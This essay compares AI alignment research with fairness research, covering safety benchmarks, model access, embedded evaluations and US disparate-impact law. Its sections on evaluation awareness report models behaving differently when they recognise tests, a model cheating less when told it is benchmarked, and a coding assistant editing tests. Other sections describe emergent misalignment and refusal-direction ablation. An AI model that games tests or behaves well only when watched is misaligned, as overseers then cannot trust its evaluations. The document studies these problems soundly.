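A model can fail a TruthfulQA question because it never learned the relevant fact. A larger model has learned more facts, so it scores higher without being any more inclined to tell the truth. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) defines the term in its title as presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

To find out which benchmarks allow this, they took the scores of 26 chat models on a range of capability tests and combined them into the weighted sum that varied most between models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a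 safer model.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37% |
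| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user | −67% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA measured capability about as well as most of them did. Roughly half the safety benchmarks had this problem of measuring capability, by Ren and colleagues' count.

A property can matter even when its benchmark scores correlate highly with general capability. If models become more truthful as they grow, that is good news. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that growth won't solve. Sycophancy was a good candidate in 2024, because more capable models were more sycophantic. But a professor who reports an improvement on TruthfulQA may only have found another way to make a model more knowledgeable.

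The bias benchmarks, which descend from fairness research, did fairly well here, but the correlation was 77% on BBQ's other questions, where the text does settle the answer. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. They also examined the DecodingTrust-Fair benchmark, in which a language model has to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. This is the old Adult task, and models that have learned more about real inequality may do worse on it, because their predictions differ more between groups.

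### Supervision without an answer key

Automatic scoring requires a known right answer, or at least a way to detect a bad one. This requirement is a fundamental difficulty for *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their overseers. If a system writes a proof or a program that no person can check, researchers can't use a benchmark to score the overseer's judgement as right or wrong.

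Researchers get around this by creating a smaller gap. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions whose answers experts know but other people can't easily find, even with a search engine. A researcher can ask non-experts to supervise a model on these questions and see whether they reach the experts' answers. This is a sensible experiment, but it only tests a gap that experts can close, so it can't show whether the same method works when nobody knows the answer.

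In practice, the questions also became capability tests. Ren and colleagues found correlations with capability of 78% for GPQA and 89% for QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that researchers use for the same purpose. They complain that many scalable oversight methods are really ways to get better answers to such questions. Researchers could remove the effect of capability by holding the model fixed and varying only the supervision, but Ren and colleagues argue that norms of this kind have historically been weak because later papers ignore them.

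They also observe that scalable oversight had attracted researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but few elsewhere. One would expect this if academics avoid problems with no agreed test, but it is not strong evidence, because academics also had less access to the most capable models.

Yu and colleagues found a similar gap in the 210 benchmarks as a whole. 170 of them (81%) test only for risks that researchers had already identified, using fixed triggers such as a list of known jailbreaks, and two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Researchers would have struggled to list the July 2026 agents' message board and break-in in advance.

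### Do the tests agree?

Refusal has the most public datasets of any topic, but the results depend heavily on which scorer is used. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark's prompts were given to 13 open models, and every answer was marked by all five scorers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of answers to its own prompts unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe.

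The safest and least safe models ranked roughly the same with every combination of prompts and scorer, but one model in the middle moved nine places. The choice of scorer seemed to matter more than the choice of prompts, although Khan and Hadfield-Menell call that result suggestive because they had so few models. The benchmarks agreed fairly well on concrete harms such as fraud, but poorly on privacy and hate.

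Desai and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement more widely, with safety benchmarks that share a label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often ranking models in nearly unrelated orders. They caution that the cause may be a concept with several parts rather than a badly made test. Still, a paper can look successful because of the benchmark its author picked.

Many developers don't report how precise their results are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

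These faults resemble those of the Adult dataset, where an arbitrary threshold changed how much accuracy models appeared to lose when they were made fairer. Adult's faults didn't stop fairness researchers from publishing, and there is little reason to expect similar faults to stop alignment researchers.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, so a model may behave well only when it is being tested. Fairness researchers did not have to worry about this, because a simple loan model gives an applicant the same score whether a bank or a professor runs it.

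*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. For a test and a real conversation picked at random, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's models, the newest did best. Because the experiment asked the models directly, it measures how well they can recognise tests, not how often they think about this unprompted.

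AI models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, and this isn't limited to models from US companies. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged that this ability increases with each generation and makes it harder to measure how often models break rules outside the laboratory. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the US level in a few months.

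Recognising a test would be harmless if it changed nothing, and the evidence on that is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did *worse* in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and a false one moved its results substantially in opposite directions.
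- In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, six models refused test-like prompts 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often than prompts resembling real use. The prompts themselves differed, so test recognition may not explain the whole gap.
- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

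The first and last results may be compatible, because peralice's line told the model both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. Together, the results suggest that a score depends partly on what a model believes its examiner wants. The error can go in either direction, so researchers can't correct for it by discounting good results by a fixed amount.

Companies have begun to measure evaluation awareness, but not completely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

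In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. One reason, according to the company's own documentation, cited in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, was the model's awareness of being tested. Three months later, in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo argued that evaluators looking for behaviour such as deception now need access to a model's internal workings.

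Access to a model's internals can help researchers test it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved during tests as it did with real users. A university can do this with any open-weight model it can run, but would need Anthropic's permission to do it with a model like Claude Opus 4.6.

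## Small models and access to frontier systems

Fairness researchers seldom needed a company's permission or a powerful computer, because most of the models they studied were tiny. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, showed how small a model could be and still match COMPAS. They took ProPublica's file of 7,214 defendants and, in their simplest version, used only two facts about each person: age and number of previous convictions. A logistic regression, one of the standard methods in statistics, turns these into a probability:

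P(new arrest) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × previous convictions

Training this model means finding the three numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂ that best fit past cases, which takes a laptop well under a second. Dressel and Farid fitted them on a random 80% of the defendants, tested the predictions on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 1,000 such splits.

| Predictor | Information about each defendant | Accuracy |
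|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | A questionnaire with 137 items | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression | Seven facts | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | Two facts | 66.8% |

The simple models also wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white defendants, so a student could study the racial disparity without access to COMPAS. The vendor, equivant, replied that its risk score uses only six inputs and that the rest of the questionnaire serves other purposes. If so, the result is less surprising, but the two-input model still did as well as the commercial product.

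But a substitute model can't show how a particular employer or bank treated its applicants. COMPAS was unusual because a Florida county released both the scores and the later arrests. The researchers who found bias in the health-care algorithm needed a hospital's internal patient records. Journalists learned about Amazon's recruiting tool from people who had worked on it, after the company had abandoned it, so outsiders had nothing to test. Auditing a real hiring, credit or health system therefore posed an access problem too, and most fairness researchers avoided it by working on public datasets. Alignment researchers can do the same only if a small language model can substitute for a frontier model as well as the two-fact formula did for COMPAS.

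### Four levels of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It usually stays on the servers of the company that built it, which decides what outsiders may do with it. The table shows what a researcher at each level of access could learn about the coding assistant that edits its tests instead of fixing the program.

| Access | What the researcher can find out | What remains unknown |
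|---|---|---|
| Using the model: sending prompts and reading answers | How often it edits the tests on a given set of tasks | Why it does so, and whether it cheats in situations nobody thought to try |
| Retraining it through an interface: uploading examples for the company's servers to train on | Whether examples of honest repairs stop the cheating, and whether a few dishonest ones bring it back | What the retraining changed inside the model |
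| Inspecting its parameters: reading and altering its internal calculations | Whether it internally distinguishes cheating from repairing, and how it behaves when the researcher suppresses that signal | Which training examples or rewards produced the behaviour |
| Seeing training records and unreleased models | When the cheating began, whether training rewarded it, and whether the company's next model does it too | Whether other companies' models do the same |

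Prompting alone is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If an assistant sabotages one program in 10,000, a researcher who gives it 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Some interfaces report the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which lets the researcher calculate how likely a particular bad answer is even if it never appears. Companies have a reason to withhold these probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of the model's size and design.

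A researcher can have one kind of access without the others. Anyone can inspect the parameters of an open-weight model, for example, but its developer may have published almost nothing about the training data.

### What researchers lacked in 2023

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed 12 AI researchers about the access they needed. Seven, all based mainly in universities, said the availability of suitable models often decided whether a project went ahead. One wanted to study how models behave after retraining but could not, because the largest downloadable models were too expensive and complicated to retrain.

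Another example was variable binding, where a user tells a model that x stands for some word and then keeps referring to x. GPT-4 did this easily, while the large downloadable models of the time struggled. Researchers could look inside the downloadable models, but doubted it was worth explaining how a model did something it could barely do.

Eight interviewees complained that companies said too little about their models. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had received no such training. This invalidated the explanation, though the observations still held.

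Bucknall and Trager classified 66 papers on AI safety by how the researchers accessed the models. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 used only models that the researchers' own organisation had built. Of the 18 from academics, 10 used downloadable models, 5 used a company's interface, 2 combined several kinds of access, and 1 used an in-house model. None of the 19 papers on alignment relied only on an interface, probably because almost three-quarters of them involved retraining. The counts overstate the companies' share of the field, since Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited those papers.

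Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, were once the least affected by limited access to frontier models. Their methods were so immature that they mostly studied toy models, some with a single layer. Anthropic now examines the internals of its most capable models for signs that they recognise when they are being tested, so limited access keeps interpretability researchers outside the companies from doing work that has become possible.

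### Proposals for wider access

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels:

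- **AL1:** the evaluator can query the model and receives minimal information about it. This might be enough for a minor update.
- **AL2:** the evaluator can also retrain the model on custom data, see some of its internals and read substantial documentation. This might suit a model with significantly greater capabilities.
- **AL3:** the evaluator has full access to the internals and comprehensive information, including a detailed breakdown of the training data and a controlled way to search it. This might suit a model whose capabilities have jumped.

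Outside evaluators need time as well as access, and time may be the easiest thing for a company to give. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly have to reuse existing tests, because they can't design new ones or repeat those that fail.

Companies worry about the security risks of giving evaluators access to their models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) addressed these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and adopted the AL1 to AL3 levels. They then rated six types of access against seven risks, which range from theft of the model to login details that still work after an evaluation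 has ended. Following familiar computer security practice, they recommended giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, and assuming that somebody will break in. Google supported the project and has an interest in security concerns being taken seriously. But evaluators would benefit too, because companies that managed these risks would have one less excuse for refusing them access.

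Both proposals cover outside evaluations of particular models, mostly around the time of release. A professor who wants to study one question for three years needs other things, above all a model that stays the same. Bucknall and Trager had asked companies to keep old versions available to researchers after newer ones came out, so that others could repeat an experiment.

### Reasons to think alignment needs frontier models

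Some behaviour shows up only in the most capable models. For example, a line that peralice added to a task sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but not by Fable 5.1. Anyone with access only to Fable 5.1 would have concluded that the line didn't matter.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Researchers cannot determine this by studying a downloaded model.

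Researchers who use a public product also run into its safeguards. Suppose one of them asks a model to escape from a test environment, to see whether it will hide what it did. If the researcher gets a refusal, they can't tell whether the model was unwilling or a separate filter stopped the request. Charnock and colleagues note that such safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that request limits can leave too few answers for a statistically meaningful result. Companies sometimes give chosen evaluators a version without the safeguards. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, found that independent researchers, by contrast, lacked legal protection and a proper channel for their findings, and that many didn't report the flaws they discovered.

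Access to a company's servers can also end without warning. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models came back on 1 July. A 19-day interruption would inconvenience most projects and seriously harm few, but doctoral students have to plan for years, and the next interruption could last longer. An open-weight model, once downloaded, keeps working whatever its developer or a government decides.

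### Reasons to think small models are enough

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes recommending that AI enslave humanity. Because the researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface, they could observe the change but not look inside the model. The effect was weaker in the open-weight models they tested.

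A few months later, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used better training data to produce the same effect in models as small as half a billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. Researchers with no connection to OpenAI could now examine how the change happened, much as biologists study a human disease in mice.

A similar example from interpretability is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each they found one pattern of internal activity that largely controlled whether the model refused a request. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These experiments required access to the models' internals, which a chat window does not provide.

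Open-weight models have also become much better. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek was judging its own product, and its estimate leaves out stronger models that companies have not released. Even so, university researchers could tolerate a six-month lag, since a paper can easily take longer than that to write and publish.

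The lag may not stay that short. In November 2026, the US began to require licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro that same month. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses the overseas chips entirely. A constant lag could also become a bigger handicap, because being six months behind means a larger gap in capability when the leading models are improving faster.

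Universities also need enough hardware to run the models they download. In the common 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which one good graphics card can provide. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 2025, needs about 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compression can reduce the memory needed considerably, but full retraining requires several times more. Many university groups therefore can't use the best open-weight models in practice, and the models they study are much further behind the frontier than three to six months.

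### When a small-model result transfers

A finding about a small model applies to a frontier model only under certain conditions:

1. The small model really shows the behaviour in question. A model that gives false answers out of ignorance can't teach anyone much about lying.
2. The behaviour has the same cause in both models, or at least the proposed remedy acts on something they share.
3. The remedy doesn't depend on the small model's weakness. Training may stop a weak coding assistant from editing its tests because it knows no other way to cheat. A stronger one might respond to the same training by cheating where nobody checks.
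4. The remedy doesn't fade as models grow. Suppose it removes 90% of the cheating at 1 billion parameters, 75% at 8 billion and 50% at 70 billion. It works at every size tested, and there is still little reason to rely on it at the frontier.

The work on emergent misalignment meets the first condition well, because Betley and colleagues found the behaviour in a large model before anyone reproduced it in a tiny one. Starting from a small model and hoping that something similar happens in a large one is riskier. The third condition is the hardest to meet for the failures that worry alignment researchers most, such as deceiving an overseer, because a model's success at these depends on how capable it is.

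University researchers can partly test the fourth condition by repeating an experiment on several sizes of the same open-weight model. But someone eventually has to try the remedy on a frontier model, and usually only the company's employees and people it has given access can do that. Dressel and Farid didn't need special access to COMPAS, because its scores were in the public file next to the outcomes.

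Lack of access to frontier models therefore does little to stop academics from publishing papers or training students in methods they can later use elsewhere. But academics will find it much harder to change how companies train their models, because a company can reasonably ask whether a result from an 8-billion-parameter model applies to its own, and they can't answer.

### Free ChatGPT for academics

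On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced two programmes for outsiders. One gives a very large number of academics free use of its models, and the other lets a few organisations study them from inside the company.

In July, OpenAI began a programme offering free ChatGPT access to 100,000 researchers in fields such as biology, mathematics and computer science. OpenAI argues in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that the benefits of frontier AI shouldn't go only to a few companies and rich laboratories. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) valued the offer at roughly $2,400 a person, the price of a $200-a-month subscription for a year. The programme is part of a $250 million initiative for science that also includes $50 million in AI resources for a group of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT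 for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places, and it held a lottery for the first 10,000 places. In November, OpenAI raised the total to as many as 200,000 researchers in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. The 50,000 new grants each cover a recipient and up to two collaborators. They are for ChatGPT Plus, a much cheaper plan than the one Axios used to value the original offer.

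This is generous, and it may well speed up research in many subjects, including alignment. An alignment researcher can use ChatGPT to write code or check a proof like anybody else. But for studying ChatGPT itself, a subscription offers only the lowest level of access, and it is inconvenient because experiments often need thousands of prompts sent automatically. OpenAI has a separate scheme for that, the Researcher Access Program, which according to R&D World gives qualifying projects credits for its programming interface. The credits help with cost, which is a real problem, since one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had found that an experiment large enough for statistical significance could get expensive, but they don't provide training records or unreleased models.

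### Embedded assessments

OpenAI's other announcement concerned embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work at a company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, trace the practice to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. They count the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face incident as the second case. Companies also gave METR remote access during this period. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

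In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four organisations the company chose, none of which is a university.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
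| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and provisionally its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

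These organisations will see things that no university can. For instance, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to investigate whether training itself gives models a reason to subvert their developer's controls. Researchers can only answer that by comparing versions of a model from different stages of training and seeing what each stage rewarded.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the arrangement falls short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. He welcomes the choice of organisations and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

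One of the assessors, Transluce, agrees with him on the central point. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for further access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will be able to test at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but is not allowed to publish any results about it. This restriction is serious because the July break-in involved a model of that kind.

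Charnock and colleagues recommend much stronger terms, including continuous assessments and a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company should have to explain any refusal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings hardly affect a company's decisions.

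OpenAI says that this is a first phase, which it links to its commitments under a White House accord, and that the assessors will get substantial access. Depending on the task, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models from different stages of training, and can talk to the staff responsible. According to an earlier OpenAI account of its external testing, the company has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. The new access goes well beyond that. OpenAI also has legitimate reasons for caution. Someone who works in its offices may come across trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, and a leaked model could be useful to criminals or foreign governments.

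The terms also give the assessors some protection. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo Research remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can say publicly how any redactions affected its conclusions, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. The critics are right that OpenAI hasn't yet kept Altman's promise, but if the second assessment goes ahead with wider access, the pilot will look more like a cautious start than a retreat.

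Universities would find such terms hard to accept even if OpenAI invited them. A doctoral student needs to publish and can't build a thesis on results that must stay secret. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods, and a restriction on working for competitors would be awkward for a student about to look for a first job. Evaluation organisations can accept these restrictions because gaining access to companies is their business.

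Other researchers will also have difficulty checking the results. ProPublica published its data, so Barenstein could find the error in it. A professor who doubts Transluce's report will be able to try similar tests on the released models, but won't have their unedited reasoning or OpenAI's internal evaluations. Outside researchers may have nothing they can rerun to check what Apollo Research and METR find in the training records.

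## Existing law

Law can help a research field in four ways. It can require the disclosure of evidence, define the wrong that researchers try to measure, impose duties that give people a reason to pay for research, and bring in partners from law schools. ProPublica, for example, got its COMPAS data because Florida law required a sheriff's office to release it. Alignment researchers have no similar legal right to OpenAI's training records.

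### What the law gave fairness

US law on unintentional discrimination goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power, an electricity company, had openly kept Black employees in its lowest-paid department. In 1965, on the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect and outlawed employment discrimination, the company began requiring new employees in its better departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. Far fewer Black than white applicants met these requirements, and Duke Power could not show that they had much to do with the work. The Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate.

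In law, a rule or practice has a *disparate impact* if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The concept applies well to algorithms because the people who build a biased model seldom intend the bias.

Title VII places the duty on employers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act places a similar one on lenders, and in 1977 its implementing regulation adopted an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. Duties like these create paid work. Lenders hire specialist firms to check their models, and someone has to search for equally useful but less discriminatory models because a bank that finds one is supposed to switch to it.

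Disclosure has been more uneven. US mortgage lenders must publish data on individual applications, including the applicant's race and sex. Large employers must report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), but the agency publishes only totals. People who sue an employer can demand its records, though these are often not made public.

Legal scholars joined the field early. Barocas and Selbst circulated a draft of *Big Data's Disparate Impact* in 2014, four months before the Montreal workshop that Barocas helped to organise, and published it in a law journal in 2016. They argued that Title VII is poorly suited to data mining. An employer can defend a practice that predicts job performance, and data mining is a way to find such predictors. If managers have always given women unfairly poor reviews, a model trained on those reviews will correctly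 predict more poor reviews for women, and the employer can cite its accuracy in court.

Title VII's poor fit with algorithms was probably good for research. If the law had fit them well, lawyers could have applied it without consulting computer scientists.

### The legal test on the bank's table

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, set out the three steps of a disparate impact case:

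1. The people suing show, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business.
3. The people suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

The four-fifths rule belongs to step 1. It comes from guidelines that four federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

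The agencies wrote the rule for hiring, but the arithmetic is the same for the hypothetical bank. Being selected for a job corresponds to *not* being flagged as a likely defaulter. The bank would approve 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 70 of 100 in group B:

50% / 70% = 0.71

This ratio is below 0.8, so the gap would count as evidence against the bank. Five and seven approvals from groups of ten applicants would give the same ratio but would be very weak evidence. Under Fisher's exact test, one of the tests that courts use, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. With 100 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the figure would be less than 1%.

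The bank has a good answer at step 2. In both groups, 80% of the people the model flagged later defaulted, compared with 20% of the unflagged people in group A and 23% in group B. Barocas and Selbst described this difficulty, in which a model is defensible because it predicts well.

At step 3, someone has to offer the bank a better model. Removing 20 flags at random from group A would lower accuracy by six points, and the bank could reasonably reject that as too large a loss. It would find it much harder to refuse a model that lowered accuracy by one point and had approval rates of 60% and 70%. Fairness researchers know how to search for such models, so this step gives them a practical role in the law.

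### How a rule of thumb became a formula

Computer scientists mostly took up step 1. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the problem to a formula that Feldman and colleagues published in 2015. The formula declares that a dataset "has disparate impact" if the favourable outcome is at most 80% as common in the minority as in the majority. Watkins and colleagues object to several changes on the way from the guidelines to this formula:

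- The agencies treated a low ratio as evidence. In the formula it became the definition, so the employer's defence and the search for alternatives disappeared.
- The agencies were deciding which employers to investigate. The formula applies to any decision about anybody.
- The agencies compared each group with the most successful one. The formula compares the minority with the majority.

The last change can reverse the result. If group A is the majority, the formula divides group B's approval rate by group A's. The ratio is then 70/50 = 1.4, and the bank's model passes.

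The result also depends on which outcome counts as favourable. Suppose another bank flags 10% of one group and 15% of the other. Its approval rates are 90% and 85%, a ratio of 0.94, which passes. Mistakenly comparing the flag rates instead gives 0.67, which fails.

Popular fairness software included the formula, so developers could calculate "disparate impact" without learning what a court would ask. Raghavan and Kim report that courts have generally declined to use even the original rule as their test. An employer can win or lose on either side of the four-fifths threshold, and the Supreme Court has called the rule no more than a rule of thumb.

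Watkins and colleagues call this "epistemic trespassing", when experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence. The criticism is fair, and it helps answer whether fairness research needed the law. Computer scientists wanted a number with some authority behind it, and they found one in the law. A misread definition worked about as well as a correct one for writing papers, but it is much less useful to a company that relies on it to avoid lawsuits.

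### The reversal in the United States

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Justice Department followed on 9 December 2025 with a rule on Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes with federal funding. The law firm Cooley explains in *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* that only intentional discrimination now breaks the department's Title VI rules.

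The next change was in lending, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule, effective 21 July 2026, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no effects test. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, quotes its one exception, which covers neutral criteria chosen as proxies for a protected characteristic with the intention of helping or harming people. As the CFPB now reads the law, a bank that deletes ethnicity from its data but uses postcodes with the same effect would therefore break the law only if it intended that effect.

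The Education Department dropped its own disparate impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports that the health department did the same on 24 July, with immediate effect and without asking for comments first. The health-care algorithm that ranked patients by cost disadvantaged Black patients, though nobody designed it to. Under the health department's new Title VI rules, that effect alone would not make its use discriminatory.

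Employment law is harder for the government to change because some of the rules are in the statute. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review, and National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date. Fairness software may soon be applying a mistaken version of the four-fifths rule after the rule's main enforcer has abandoned it.

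The government argues that employers who fear being sued over unequal outcomes will hire by race to even them out. This worry has some basis, because the easiest way to pass the four-fifths test is to adjust the selection rates, and many fairness methods do that. But the objection is weaker against the law than against the computer scientists' formula, because the three-step test already lets an employer keep an unequal practice that it can justify, unless someone finds an equally useful alternative.

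Researchers may also lose data, which would be harder to work around than the lack of a legal theory. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the workforce reports that employers file.

### What survives

A president can change how agencies enforce a statute but can't repeal it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the DOJ's June opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. Congress wrote the burdens of proof for disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so mortgage applicants can still sue under it.

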